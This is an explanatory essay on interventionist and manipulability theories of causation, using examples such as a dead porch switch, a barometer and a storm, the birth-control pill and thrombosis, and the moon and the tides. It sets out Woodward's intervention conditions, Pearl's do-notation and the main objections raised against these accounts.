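# Defining Causation by Intervention, and Whether Causal Claims Can Be Certain

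## The question and the terms needed to discuss it

Causation is the relation between a cause and its effect, such as the flip of a light switch and the lighting of a lamp. Philosophers disagree about what that relation is. Manipulability theories start from the fact that people use causes to get effects. They hold that X causes Y when changing X in the right way would change Y. The philosopher James Woodward developed the idea most fully, as interventionism, in *Making Things Happen* (2003). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, philosophers were until recently much less receptive to the idea than statisticians and experimenters. Cook and Campbell wrote in their influential 1979 text on experimental design, "Causation implies that by varying one factor I can make another vary."

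Suppose you flip the switch by the door of an unfamiliar room, the lamp comes on, and you conclude that the switch controls the lamp. That conclusion raises three questions. The first is whether it means only that flips and light go together, or also that the lamp would have stayed dark if you had left the switch alone. The second is how reliably the lamp has to respond, since a switch with a loose contact may work three times in ten and still be what lights the lamp when it does light. The third is how sure you can be that nothing else lit the lamp, such as a motion sensor or a timer that happened to go off at that moment. These questions are easy to confuse, and answering one often doesn't answer the others. The third has no obvious stopping point, and David Hume raised a version of it in the eighteenth century about causal knowledge in general.

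### Observing and setting

A variable is a feature that can take different values, such as whether a switch is up or down, or whether a person smokes. Two variables correlate when knowing the value of one helps you predict the value of the other. They can correlate without either causing the other if some other factor affects both. Such a factor is a confounder, and a hidden confounder is one that nobody has measured.

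Take a porch lamp that runs on a light sensor. By the door there is also an old switch. An electrician took out its wires years ago, but the family has never noticed, and they tend to push it up when night falls. Darkness is then a confounder. It moves the switch, by way of the family's habits, and it lights the lamp, by way of the sensor. Say that half of all checks on the porch fall in the dark, and that the sensor is a poor one, so that the lamp burns in 90 percent of the dark checks and 10 percent of the daylight ones, wherever the switch happens to be. Someone looks at the porch 200 times and notes what the switch and the lamp are doing. Then the same person makes another 200 checks, but this time tosses a coin before each one and sets the switch accordingly. With these invented numbers, the expected results are:

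| | Checks in the dark | Checks in daylight | Lamp on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch found up | 80 | 20 | 74 of 100 |
| Switch found down | 20 | 80 | 26 of 100 |
| Switch set up by coin toss | 50 | 50 | 50 of 100 |
| Switch set down by coin toss | 50 | 50 | 50 of 100 |

Finding the switch up raises the probability of darkness from 50 to 80 percent, and the darkness explains why the lamp is then on with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. To someone who only observes, the switch therefore seems to work rather well. But pushing the switch up doesn't make it dark. Half the checks still fall at night, so the lamp is on at its usual rate of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.50.

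The computer scientist Judea Pearl has a notation for this difference. P(lamp on | switch = up) is the probability that the lamp is on given that you observe the switch to be up, here 0.74. P(lamp on | do(switch = up)) is the probability that the lamp is on given that you have set the switch to up, here 0.50. The expression do(X=x) means that an intervention has set X to the value x. An intervention, roughly, is a change to X that can affect Y only through X and is unconnected with Y's other causes. Woodward gives the full definition in four conditions. The coin toss qualifies as an intervention because the coin has nothing to do with nightfall, but the family's evening habit doesn't qualify because it is connected with nightfall.

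In the mathematics behind the notation, Pearl represents a causal system as a set of equations, one for each variable. Each equation gives the variable's value in terms of its direct causes and an error term for everything the model omits. To intervene on X is to replace its equation with X = x and leave the others unchanged. In the porch example, intervening on the switch removes the equation that makes the switch depend on the darkness, but keeps the one that makes the lamp depend on the darkness.

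This matters because two sets of equations can fit exactly the same observations but predict different results from interventions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a small example with the equations Y = aX + U and Z = bX + cY + V, where U and V are the error terms. Substituting the first equation into the second gives Z = dX + W, where d = b + ac and W = cU + V. Replacing the original equation for Z with this one leaves the solutions unchanged, so no record of X, Y and Z, however long, could favour one pair of equations over the other. Yet an intervention that raises Y by one unit will change Z by c units if the original pair describes the causal structure, and will leave Z unchanged if the rewritten pair does.

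Epidemiologists often summarise a comparison like the one on the porch as a relative risk, the rate of an outcome among the exposed divided by its rate among the unexposed. If "switch up" is the exposure and "lamp on" is the outcome, the relative risk is 74/26, or about 2.8, when one observes the switch. When one sets the switch, it is 50/50, or 1, which means no difference. A relative risk well above 1 can therefore come entirely from a confounder. Relative risk also doesn't show how common the outcome is. It is 2 for a disease that affects 2 in 10,000 of the exposed and 1 in 10,000 of the unexposed, and also for one that affects 80 percent and 40 percent.

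### Kinds of event and single events

The porch table describes what happens over many checks. Similarly, "Smoking causes lung cancer" is a general causal claim, which is about kinds of event. "Smoking caused this man's cancer" is a single-case causal claim. Philosophers often mark the difference with letters. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation*, for example, uses capital C and E for classes of event and small c and e for a particular cause and effect.

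A general causal claim can be true even when the corresponding claim about a single case is false. A properly wired switch controls its lamp, but last night a timer may have turned the lamp on just before you reached the switch. Likewise, smoking can cause lung cancer even if one smoker's tumour had another cause.

Both sorts of claim involve counterfactuals, which are statements about what would happen, or would have happened, if things were different. For the general claim, the counterfactual is that the rate of lung cancer in this population would fall if people stopped smoking. An experimenter can test a claim like this by treating two similar groups differently. For the single case, the counterfactual is about whether one man would have fallen ill without the cigarettes. Nobody can repeat his life without them, so the evidence has to come from other people or from details of his case.

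### Two meanings of "80 percent"

Suppose someone proposes that we call X a cause of Y only at 80 percent or above. The proposal could set a frequency threshold, which is how often the effect must follow. A switch would then count as a cause of the light if the lamp responds to at least 80 flips in 100. Or the proposal could set a confidence threshold, which is how probable the causal claim must be before we assert it or act on it, however often the lamp responds.

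How often a cause produces its effect is different from how confident you can be that it is a cause. Suppose the switch with the loose contact lights the lamp in 30 percent of flips, and the lamp never comes on while the switch is down. After a thousand trials in which a coin toss decides the switch's position, you could be almost certain that the switch influences the lamp. That claim would pass any reasonable confidence threshold but fall far short of the 80 percent frequency threshold. Now suppose you flip a different switch three times and the lamp comes on each time, but a friend in the next room also has a switch and may be lighting the lamp as a prank. The observed frequency is 100 percent, yet you might still be less than 80 percent confident that your switch lit the lamp.

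In ordinary speech, the same sentence can express either a frequency or a degree of confidence. "There's an 80 percent chance that this chemical causes cancer" could mean that 80 of every 100 people exposed to it will get cancer because of it. It could also mean that the speaker is 80 percent sure that it causes any cancer at all, perhaps in only one person in a million. The same ambiguity arises with 51 percent or any other figure. A confidence threshold, unlike a frequency threshold, also raises the question of what is at stake. An electrician about to touch a bare wire will want much more than 51 percent confidence that the switch has cut the current.

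### Causes as handles

The idea that causes are means of control became an explicit theory fairly recently. Price (2014), in *Causation, Intervention and Agency*, traces it to R. G. Collingwood, Douglas Gasking and G. H. von Wright, and tentatively to Frank Ramsey in 1929.

Collingwood, a philosopher of history, held in 1940 that "cause" has several senses. In the sense used in medicine and engineering, a cause is something "in our power to produce or prevent", and by producing or preventing it we produce or prevent its effect. Strandin (2020), in *Taking Control*, stresses that for Collingwood, "mosquito bites cause malaria" simply *means* that people can prevent malaria by preventing the bites. On this view, the cause of an event for any given person is whichever of its conditions that person can control, so two people may rightly name different causes for the same event. Popa (2016), in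 *Collingwood and Manipulability-based Approaches to Causation*, quotes Collingwood's remark that "for a mere spectator there are no causes".

Gasking (1955) compared causal knowledge to recipes to explain why cause and effect are not interchangeable. People have a general technique for making things hot, putting them on a fire. They have no general technique for making things glow, but the heating technique also makes iron glow. So heat causes the glow in iron, not the other way around. Gasking thus tied causation to what people in general can do, whereas Collingwood had tied it to the individual. Strandin objects that under Gasking's conditions no effect can itself be a cause, so there can be no causal chains, which seems to be a fatal flaw.

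*Explanation and Understanding Revisited* presents von Wright's version (1971), in which p is a cause of q exactly when people could bring about q by doing p, or could end or prevent q by suppressing p. "Doing" and "bringing about" sound causal, which would make the definition circular. In a passage from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *An Early Version of an Agency Theory*, von Wright answers that an action does not cause its own result. The link between them is logical, because nobody has performed the action unless the result occurs. Collingwood had likewise held that the movements of the finger are the turning of a switch, not a means of turning it.

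Peter Menzies and Huw Price (1993) hold that A causes B if and only if bringing about A would be an effective way for a free agent to bring about B. It is effective if B would be more probable, given a free choice to bring about A, than it ordinarily is. The dead switch on the porch doesn't count as a cause of the lamp being on, provided that the free choice doesn't depend on whether it is dark, because the lamp's chance of being on is still 50 percent when someone chooses to push the switch up.

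Pearl and Woodward then defined intervention without reference to a human agent. For them, whether a change is an intervention depends on how it fits into the surrounding causes, so a natural event can qualify and a deliberate act can fail to. This makes "intervention" an openly causal notion, which can't be used to define causation in non-causal terms, as Woodward accepts. In the definition that Popa quotes from Woodward's 2003 book, X is a direct cause of Y, relative to a chosen set of variables, if and only if some possible intervention on X would change Y or its probability distribution while other interventions hold the remaining variables fixed.

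Pearl belongs in this line only with a qualification: Strandin points out that Pearl defines the *size* of a causal effect by intervention but does not hold that causation itself depends on possible interventions. *Does Obesity Shorten Life?* describes manipulations in the framework of structural causal models as "merely convenient means of interrogating nature", and causal relations as existing regardless of them.

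The main rivals of these theories don't mention control. On a regularity theory, c causes e if events like e regularly follow events like c. On a probability-raising theory, a cause makes its effect more probable, even after we account for any common cause. On a physical-process theory, an unbroken process must run from cause to effect and transfer energy, momentum or some other conserved quantity. The theories can give different answers in ordinary cases. If a gardener forgets to water a plant and it dies, the failure is a cause of the death on an interventionist account, because watering would have made a difference, but not on a simple process theory, because nothing passed from the gardener to the plant.

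## The barometer and the storm: what counts as an intervention

When air pressure drops, a barometer's needle falls and a storm often follows. The needle predicts the storm but does not cause it. Any theory that ties causation to manipulation has to get this case right, and the obvious way is to imagine moving the needle by hand and watching the weather. On Menzies and Price's agency theory, the correlation between needle and storm should disappear once a free agent sets the needle.

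The correlation between the needle and storms may survive even when an experimenter sets the needle. Suppose the experimenter checks the air pressure on another instrument each morning and sets the needle to match. If storms follow 80 percent of low-pressure mornings and 10 percent of high-pressure ones, they will follow 80 percent of the mornings when the needle is low and 10 percent of those when it is high, just as they would if nobody had touched it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the experimenter's act can still be free in either of the usual senses. Nobody forces the choice, and even a choice that nothing determines can correlate with the pressure.

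### Four ways for the test to go wrong

Whether an act counts as an intervention depends on how it is connected with everything else, not on whether it is free. Woodward and Christopher Hitchcock set four conditions, M1 to M4, that a change I must meet to be an intervention on X with respect to Y. Each rules out a way Y could change along with X even though X has no influence on Y.

The experimenter who looks at the pressure violates M3, which says that an intervention must not have a cause that also affects Y by a route that bypasses X. The pressure influences where the experimenter puts the needle, and it also causes the storm independently of the needle. Using a coin toss to decide where to put the needle would satisfy M3, because air pressure doesn't influence how the coin lands. Strandin gives a more everyday example, in which someone presses a button just as a light on the wall comes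 on, and a horn sounds. The button may have sounded the horn, or the light may have prompted the person to press the button and also set off the horn through a circuit. Volunteers for a treatment can mislead in the same way, if good health made them both volunteer and recover.

Suppose a coin decides who gets an inert drug, so that M3 holds. The patients who swallow it may still do better than those who get nothing, because being given a drug has a placebo effect. Ingesting the drug is then correlated with recovery but doesn't cause it. M2 therefore requires that the intervention not affect Y by any route that bypasses X. Blinding, which keeps patients from knowing what they got, guards against this problem. Interventions needn't be human actions, but a weather front that moves the barometer's needle still doesn't count as one. It violates M2 because it moves the needle by lowering the pressure,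 and the lower pressure also brings the storm.

M1 requires the intervention to be the only cause of X. To see why, suppose the experimenter flips a coin to choose whether to nudge the needle slightly up or down, while the needle stays attached to the mechanism that responds to the pressure. Low readings will still come mostly from low pressure, so they will still be correlated with storms. To satisfy M1, the experimenter has to detach the needle and set its position by the coin flip alone.

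This is stricter than necessary. Frederick Eberhardt and Richard Scheines (2007) studied "soft" interventions, which add an independent source of variation to X and leave its other causes at work. For example, an experiment might give people random sums of money on top of their ordinary incomes. The nudges to the needle also qualify, provided one checks whether storms correlate with the nudges rather than with the readings. Storms don't correlate with the nudges, so by this test the needle still doesn't count as a cause of storms. According to Strandin, Woodward has since accepted soft interventions and dropped the demand that X lose its other causes.

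M4 requires the intervention to leave Y's other causes as they were, apart from those on the path from I through X to Y. In his 2003 book, Woodward states this as a requirement that I be statistically independent of any cause of Y that works by a route bypassing X. M2 and M3 do not guarantee this independence, because two things can be correlated although neither affects the other and they share no cause. Papineau (2025), in *Causal inference and the metaphysics of causation*, repeats Elliott Sober's example: the water level in Venice and the price of bread in London have both risen since 1800, so each predicts the other. The same kind of correlation arises if an experimenter decides in advance to raise the needle one notch a day and the pressure happens to climb that week. The plan has no causal link with the pressure, yet storms become rarer as the needle goes up. M4 would add nothing to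 M2 and M3 if every correlation had a causal explanation, but Woodward does not assume that.

If we detach the needle and flip a coin each morning to set it low or high, all four conditions hold. If the pressure is low on half of all mornings, storms follow 45 percent of the low settings and 45 percent of the high ones.

### Pearl's version

Pearl reaches the same verdict in fewer steps. Suppose the equations are Needle = a × Pressure + U and Storm = b × Pressure + V, where U and V are error terms. To set the needle, Pearl replaces the first equation with, say, Needle = 980. The second equation doesn't include the needle, so the storm doesn't change.

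This describes a change to a model without saying how anyone could bring it about, whereas M1 to M4 describe an event that an experimenter might try to produce or look for. Woodward's interventions are also relative to a particular effect. Suppose a shopkeeper sets the needle to "fair" every Saturday and to "rain" on other days. If storms are no more common on Saturdays, this is an intervention on the needle with respect to storms, but not with respect to the number of customers, because Saturday affects both the needle and the customers. As Strandin explains, Pearl also requires that nothing in the modelled system cause the intervention, so the shopkeeper's habit doesn't count as an intervention if the model includes the day of the week.

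M1 to M4 define an intervention relative to an effect so that they can be used to define what it is for X to cause Y without mentioning the link between them. Pearl's intervention on X is awkward for this purpose because it leaves every other mechanism intact, including any that leads from X to Y, so the definition would already mention that link.

Pearl and Woodward also measure effects slightly differently. Suppose a field yields 40 bushels without fertiliser and each bag adds 3. Pearl's causal effect of two bags is the total yield of 46 bushels, which includes what the soil and rain contributed. Woodward's is the difference between using two bags and none, which is 6 bushels. The choice of measure matters little, because subtracting Pearl's figure for no bags from his figure for two gives Woodward's. But when causes interact, the difference depends on background conditions. Fertiliser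 may add 3 bushels a bag in a wet year and none in a drought.

### Routes that cancel

If some intervention on X would change Y, then X causes Y, and Woodward calls X a *total cause* of Y. X can also cause Y without being a total cause.

Suppose X affects Y directly and also through Z:

Z = bX

Y = aX + cZ

Substituting the first equation into the second gives Y = (a + bc)X. If a = −bc, no intervention on X alone will change Y. For example, if a = 6, b = 2 and c = −3, raising X by one unit adds 6 to Y directly but also raises Z by 2, which subtracts 6 from Y, so the two effects cancel. If a separate intervention holds Z fixed, cutting it off from X, then raising X by one unit raises Y by 6. X is therefore a *direct cause* of Y, relative to the set of variables X, Y and Z, even though it is not a total cause.

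Germund Hesslow's 1976 example, which Papineau discusses, gives the equations a medical interpretation. Birth-control pills promote thrombosis, the formation of blood clots. They also prevent pregnancy, which itself promotes thrombosis. Suppose, with invented figures, that among 100,000 women the pill directly causes 30 thromboses a year and prevents 30 by preventing pregnancies. The relative risk is then 1, and a study that looked only at the pill and thrombosis would find no association. A health ministry that cares only about the number of thromboses might be content with that. But a woman who can't become pregnant and takes the pill for another reason would get the added risk without the offsetting benefit.

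Correlations can mislead even more badly here. The pill and thrombosis are uncorrelated with each other, but both are correlated with pregnancy. By the usual rules for inferring causes from correlations, the pill and thrombosis would therefore be independent causes of pregnancy. An exact balance between the pill's opposing influences on thrombosis would be a freak, as Papineau says, but an approximate one is enough to mislead a researcher with a limited sample. A cause can also be uncorrelated with its effect without opposing influences. In an example of Pearl's, a bell rings if two fair coins show the same face. Setting one coin to heads or tails leaves the chance of a ring at one half, but if the other coin is held at heads, the first coin determines whether the bell rings.

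Woodward's most general notion is the *contributing cause*. X is a contributing cause of Y if a chain of direct causes leads from X to Y and some intervention on X would change Y while other interventions hold fixed everything not on the chain. The chain alone is not enough. In Michael McDermott's example, a dog bites a bomber's right hand, so the bomber presses the detonator with the left hand instead, and the bomb explodes. The bite causes the left-handed press and the press causes the explosion, but the bite doesn't cause the explosion, because it affects only which hand presses the detonator, and either hand would have set off the bomb.

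### The two gunmen

The definitions so far concern variables in general. Woodward's method for a single event is much the same, but it restricts the values at which the other variables can be held fixed.

One gunman shoots and kills a man. A second gunman would have shot him if the first had not. On a simple counterfactual test, the first gunman is not a cause of the death, because the man would have died anyway. The variables G1 and G2 are 1 if the first and second gunmen shoot, respectively, and 0 if they don't. Then G2 = 1 − G1, and the man dies if either variable is 1. Setting G1 to 0 makes G2 equal 1, so he still dies. But if we intervene to hold G2 at 0, its actual value since the second gunman did not shoot, the death depends only on whether the first gunman shoots.

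Geneticists do this in the laboratory, although it can look like a trick to save the theory. Some traits have a backup, so if one group of genes fails, another becomes active and produces the trait. To find out what the first group does, geneticists disable the backup and then vary the first group.

Holding the other variables at their actual values doesn't solve every case. Suppose both gunmen shoot at once and either bullet would have killed the man. If we hold G2 at its actual value of 1, the man dies whatever the first gunman does, so the first gunman doesn't count as a cause of the death. By the same reasoning, neither does the second. To avoid that result, we have to hold G2 at a value it did not have. Papineau accepts that some cases seem to require this, which makes the rule for single cases more complicated than the idea behind it.

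### The word "cause" in the definition

M1, M2 and M3 all contain the word "cause", so the account looks circular.

Woodward replies that the circularity doesn't involve the claim being tested. To find out whether the needle causes storms, you need to know that the coin controls the needle, that the coin doesn't affect the weather in any other way, and that the weather doesn't affect the coin. If you also had to know already whether the needle causes storms, it would be hard to see how anyone could learn about a cause from an experiment.

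As a defence of experiments this seems right. Whether it also defends a definition is another matter. Henk de Regt, in a review of Woodward's book, accepted the reply for a theory of how to test causal claims but not for a theory of what they mean. Clark Glymour called the definition "ill-founded", since it could never identify a direct cause from scratch. (Critics have also found a regress in checking that something is an intervention.)

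Strandin turns this complaint into a proof that Woodward's definition leads to an endless regress, which is worse for Woodward than a circle. An ordinary definition lets you replace the defined word with words you already understand, but Woodward's conditions for "cause" themselves contain the word "cause". Strandin says it doesn't help that the conditions leave out the particular claim about needle and storm, because causing in general is what needs defining. Some definitions refer to themselves harmlessly. For example, an ancestor is a parent or an ancestor of a parent, and this works because "parent" gives the definition a starting point. Woodward's definition has no starting point, because for X to be a cause, there must be a possible I that causes X, and for I to be a cause, there must be a further one that causes I, and so on.

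Strandin shows that more than one relation can satisfy Woodward's conditions, so the conditions don't jointly fix the meaning of "cause" either. The familiar causal story about the pressure, the needle, the storm and the coin satisfies them, but so does a story in which nothing causes anything and the same correlations have no explanation. The pressure causes the storm only if there is a possible intervention on the pressure, and an intervention would have to cause the pressure to change. In the second story nothing causes anything, so there are no interventions, and therefore the pressure doesn't cause the storm. The proof also works for soft interventions.

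Conditions that hold in a world without causes can't be the whole meaning of "cause". One could repair the definition by stipulating that, for any two factors, an intervention on one with respect to the other is always possible. Strandin thinks this may work, but it would put "a vast causal structure" into the world by definition. We would assume less if we gave up trying to define causation and kept only the part of the theory that experimenters use: if Y changes under an intervention on X, then X causes Y. Strandin accepts this part as true. It lets people who already know some causes find others, but it doesn't explain how anyone learned the first ones.

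### Salt, water and wine

Direct causation is relative to a set of variables, and this raises a different worry. If what causes what depends on which variables somebody chose to include, causation seems like a matter of perspective.

The philosopher Michael Strevens pressed this objection in 2007. People who eat salty food drink more bottled water, and salty food also promotes heart disease. Suppose an experimenter gets people to drink more water by feeding them salt. Strevens argued that if the model contains only water and heart disease, it leaves out salt's separate effect on heart disease, so feeding people salt counts as an intervention on their drinking. Heart disease then increases, so drinking water counts as a cause of it.

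Woodward answered that he never meant being a contributing cause to be relative to a set of variables. X is a contributing cause of Y, without qualification, if it counts as one relative to at least one set. This works only if adding variables to a set never stops X from counting as a cause. Otherwise, a single set that left out the confounder would make water a cause of heart disease, even if water no longer counted as one once the confounder was added.

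Strevens then tried to construct a case in which adding variables does make a cause disappear. In his example, salty food makes people drink either bottled water or red wine, never both. The salt also hardens the arteries, which raises the risk of heart disease, but the wine lowers the risk by just enough to cancel the increase. In a model that leaves out both wine and arteries, the salt seems to have no effect on the heart. But if the experimenter counts only the people who drank water because of the salt, their risk is higher, because none of them drank wine. Water again looks like a cause, until someone adds the arteries to the model.

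McCain (2015) replies in *Interventionism Defended* that the salt was never an intervention, even in the small model. To see whether salt affects the heart by a route that bypasses the water, one holds the water fixed and varies the salt. In the simple version of the case, the experimenter could lock people in a room with a fixed ration of water and vary how much salty food they eat, and heart disease would vary with the salt.

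The version with wine fails for the same reason, which is easy to check with the coefficients in Strandin's model of it. Hardened arteries add 0.2 to the risk, wine subtracts 0.4, and half of the salt eaters drink wine, so the net effect of salt is 0.2 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0. Holding the water fixed removes this balance and reveals the side route. If nobody may drink water, all the salt eaters drink wine, and the effect of salt is 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2. If everybody must drink water, none of them drinks wine, and the effect is +0.2.

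McCain goes further and argues that no example of this kind could succeed. He seems to be right about hidden side routes that cancel out. If such a route cancels out whenever one holds X fixed, it also does so during the test of X, so it can't produce a false result there. Strevens's example seemed to be an exception only because the choice between water and wine tied the side route to X.

Some relativity remains because, as Peter Menzies pointed out in 2006, people disagree about which possibilities are serious enough to include as variables and which to treat as fixed background. After a house fire, an investigator will treat the faulty wire as something that could have been different, and will usually treat the oxygen in the air as given. Strandin regards such choices as practical. Two people can choose differently and still agree on what would happen if someone changed the wire or removed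 the oxygen.

### A method, or a theory of what causation is?

Woodward has increasingly presented interventionism as methodology, or advice about how to think. On this reading, anyone who makes a causal claim should be able to describe an experiment, even an imaginary one, that would support it, because doing so leads to clearer claims and better inferences. The advice also applies to non-experimental data. The task there, according to Woodward's article in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is to infer how an experiment would come out without doing it.

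The same article uses this to answer Nancy Cartwright, who had complained that interventionism confuses causation with one way of testing for it. Woodward accepts other tests, but says that the claims they support are still about what would happen under an intervention.

Treating the theory as a method greatly weakens the circularity objection, since methodological advice need not define its terms from scratch. But *Making Things Happen* set out to give the content of causal claims, and Strandin can find no place where Woodward has withdrawn that aim. And if the theory is only a useful way of thinking, it is unclear why the sense in which an intervention must be "possible" should matter so much.

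Woodward's 2020 paper "Flagpoles anyone?" again raised the question of where method ends and metaphysics begins. In it, Woodward asks what gives causation its direction, so that a flagpole's height causes the length of its shadow and not the reverse. He points out that if you measure many flagpoles at various times of day, their heights will be uncorrelated with the angle of the sun, while the length of the shadow will be correlated with both. Causes that don't affect each other are usually statistically independent, so we can infer from this pattern that height and angle are the causes and the shadow is the effect. Woodward adds that this independence is part of the objective basis of causal direction, not just a symptom of it.

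Elliott and Lange (2021), in *Running it up the flagpole to see if anyone salutes*, accept that the pattern is good evidence but deny that it is the basis of anything. Suppose someone spends a day blowing up flagpoles, and by coincidence the heights of those left standing each hour are correlated with the sun's angle. The shadows still depend on the heights. To meet the objection that independence concerns the underlying chances, so a fluke doesn't matter, Elliott and Lange imagine two kinds of particle that pop into existence at two places, with chances that the laws of nature make rise and fall together. Neither particle affects the other, so they are causally but not statistically independent, and each still pushes on its neighbours in the usual direction.

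Woodward had already said that he was not concerned with worlds very different from ours. That limit is fair for a method, but it is harder to accept in an account of what causal direction *consists in*. If causes in the strange world have a direction without these statistics, causes in our world could too. Elliott and Lange think an interventionist should look elsewhere for what makes it true that moving the pole would change the shadow and not the other way round.

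### Accounts that do without interventions

David Lewis proposed an answer in the 1970s that uses no causal words. To evaluate "if the needle had been low, there would have been a storm", he considers the possible worlds in which the needle is low and which otherwise most resemble ours. Resemblance depends most on avoiding widespread violations of the laws of nature, then on matching the actual facts over as large a region as possible, and less on avoiding small, local violations. In the closest world, therefore, the air pressure is just as it was and a tiny miracle moves the needle. There is no storm in that world, so the needle is not a cause.

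Lewis's miracle, much like Woodward's coin, changes the needle's position independently of the pressure. Because Lewis's account uses only laws and facts, it might also define causation without causal terms, which Woodward can't do. But its ranking of similarities looks designed to give the right answers. Woodward suggests that the ranking works only because it happens to pick out roughly the relationships that continue to hold under intervention.

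The two approaches can also disagree. Suppose a radio gets a station only at 101.5, and the dial happens to be set there. Someone claims that if the dial were anywhere between 100 and 103, we would hear the station. On Lewis's theory the claim is true, because the closest world where the dial is in that range is the actual one, and there we hear the station. An interventionist considers all the ways of setting the dial within that range and says the claim is false, because most of them give only noise. The interventionist's answer is the useful one for someone who wants to control the radio.

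Papineau offers an alternative of 2025 that starts from laws. His example is weight, anxiety and blood pressure. Blood pressure depends on the other two, and each of the three has its own error term, or "noise term" as Papineau calls it:

Weight = e₁

Anxiety = e₂

Blood pressure = a × Weight + b × Anxiety + e₃

These equations are equally valid as algebra if we rearrange them to put blood pressure first and derive weight and anxiety from it. But the rearrangement replaces the original noise terms, which were independent of one another, with mixtures of them that are correlated. For Papineau, X causes Y if and only if X is an ancestor of Y in a system of laws whose noise terms are independent.

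He once held that causal structure was only a pattern of correlations, and he gave up that view partly because of the pill example. When the pill's two routes cancel, the correlation vanishes, but the laws along each route still hold. The barometer shows why the noise terms matter. The correlations among pressure, needle and storm alone are equally compatible with the needle moving the pressure, which then brings the storm. A noise term such as a worn spring, which affects the reading but is uncorrelated with the pressure, rules this out, because if the needle moved the pressure, the spring would be correlated with the pressure too.

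A worn spring is very close to a soft intervention on the needle, so Papineau and Woodward look to the same features of the world. They differ over the order of explanation. Menzies had asked whether Y changes under an intervention on X because X causes Y, or whether X causes Y because Y changes under an intervention on X. Papineau takes the first view. Someone who wants to prevent storms should ask whether, among days with the same pressure, storms are rarer when the needle is high. They aren't, so pushing the needle up won't prevent storms, and nobody had to intervene on anything to find this out. On this view, an intervention is a way to measure causation rather than what causation consists in. It is a special arrangement in which X is uncorrelated with Y's other causes, so the simple correlation between X and Y shows whether X causes Y.

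Elliott and Lange's particle example is a problem for Papineau's theory too, though, because he also bases causal direction on statistical independence. He considers a similar case, an otherwise empty world in which one hard particle bumps into another and sets it moving. He replies that we can perhaps conceive of such a world, but that it isn't possible. This reply probably won't satisfy readers who find it obvious that the first particle moved the second.

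## The moon and the tides: causes that nobody can manipulate

The moon's gravity causes the tides, but nobody can move the moon. This is a problem for a theory that defines causes as means of control, and better technology might not solve it. Suppose someone moved the moon by sending another massive body past it. That body's gravity would also affect the tides directly, violating condition M2. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, every physical process that could move the moon may have a side effect of this kind. *Causal Interactionism* (Van Aken 2018) gives another example of a cause nobody can manipulate, the asteroid that wiped out the dinosaurs. The same problem arises in much of astronomy and geology.

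### Volcanoes and earthquakes

Von Wright considered the eruption of Vesuvius, which caused the destruction of Pompeii even though people can't make volcanoes erupt. He broke the disaster into smaller events, such as a stone falling from a great height and killing a man, or a roof collapsing under a load. People can drop stones and load roofs, so these links pass his test. This works fairly well for Pompeii, but less well for two galaxies that attract each other, since people can't produce any part of that attraction. Von Wright would have to say that the galaxies are similar to falling stones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the obvious similarity is that the same law of gravity applies to both, which has nothing to do with agency.

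Menzies and Price faced the same problem with the 1989 San Francisco earthquake. Friction between continental plates caused it, but nobody has ever caused an earthquake by moving the plates. They considered saying that an agent who could move the plates would be able to cause earthquakes that way. They rejected this because the conditions that would test a thing's dispositions can also change or hide them. For example, a giant strong enough to push a continent might alter the fault just by standing on it.

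They appealed to resemblance instead. They argued that when an agent can bring about B by bringing about A, this is because of certain intrinsic, non-causal features of the situation. If another situation has the same features, we can infer that A causes B there too, even if nobody can manipulate A. For example, seismologists can simulate the movement of plates, and the simulation resembles the real fault in the essential respects.

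Woodward asks what those respects are. A small model can look like the original but behave differently, because processes that hardly matter on a laboratory bench can become important over hundreds of kilometres. A simulation resembles the fault in the right way only if the same *causal* processes are at work in both. Menzies and Price wanted to explain causation through the experience of acting, so they needed a non-causal account of resemblance, but they didn't supply one.

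### Price's defence of the agent's perspective

Price later stopped trying to define causation in non-causal terms. He now calls his project "philosophical anthropology", the study of why creatures like us came to think in causal terms. Such an anthropologist can use causal words freely, as long as the people under study could start using causal concepts without already having them. To do that, they had to be agents but didn't need a concept of agency.

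Price also argues that Woodward faces the same difficulty. We all believe that there is causation inside the sun, where nobody will ever intervene, and that causes there precede their effects. If Woodward infers this from non-causal similarities between the sun and places nearer home, then such similarities exist, and Menzies and Price can use them too. If he relies on general principles, such as the principle that the laws of physics are the same everywhere, they can do the same. Price's argument seems right, although appealing to general principles helps only an agency theorist who, like the later Price, has given up on defining causation in non-causal terms.

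The remaining dispute is whether causation depends on us. Menzies and Price compared causation to colour. On one familiar theory, to be red is to look red to normal observers in standard conditions. Sunsets were still red before anyone saw them, because we apply our present standard to the past. Similarly, the moon caused tides before there were any agents.

Price later compared the word "cause" to the word "foreigner". Foreigners are real, and we can count them, but people across the border correctly apply the word to us. He thinks that beings whose time ran in the opposite direction to ours would disagree with us in the same way about which of two events was the cause.

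Price finds a more ordinary example in Woodward's own book. A patient dies for lack of antibiotics. A stranger in a distant city could have brought some, but we don't call the stranger's absence a cause because we don't consider the visit a serious possibility. Woodward accepts that this makes causal judgements slightly subjective. Price thinks the example illustrates a general point, that what we call a cause depends on what a deliberating agent treats as fixed and what as open to choice.

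Woodward objects that if only correlations are "really out there", it would be wasteful for animals to evolve the habit of distinguishing causes from correlations. Price replies that "here" and "now" aren't features of the world apart from us either, yet nobody could use a map without knowing which point on it is "here".

Price imagines a remote region connected to ours only by two wormholes. A clock sent through one would arrive running in the opposite direction to a clock sent through the other. What we could control in that region, and how, would then depend on which wormhole we used. Someone who thinks that causal direction is independent of any viewpoint would have to say that one answer about the region's causal direction is right, even if nobody could find out which. The argument gives some reason to doubt that causal direction is objective, but no reason to doubt that the moon and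 the tides are connected, whichever of them one calls the cause.

Van Aken thinks that Price's and Woodward's views are closer than the two believe. He argues that both make causation objective only in a relative sense, and that Woodward's theory also relies on agency, though in the form of deliberate reasoning rather than bodily action.

### Moving the moon on paper

Woodward answers the problem of the tides by asking whether we can use a well-supported theory to work out what would happen to them if the moon's pull changed and nothing else did. He doesn't require an agent or a physically possible way to move the moon. Newton's theory is enough. The moon's tide-raising force is inversely proportional to the cube of its distance, so if the moon were twice as far away, the force would be one-eighth as strong. The sun also raises tides, and its pull would stay the same.

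This is an advantage over asking what would happen if *people* moved the moon. The very early universe, for instance, was too hot for atoms to exist, let alone people. It is hard to imagine what people could have done there, but a physicist can still calculate what would have followed from a different temperature.

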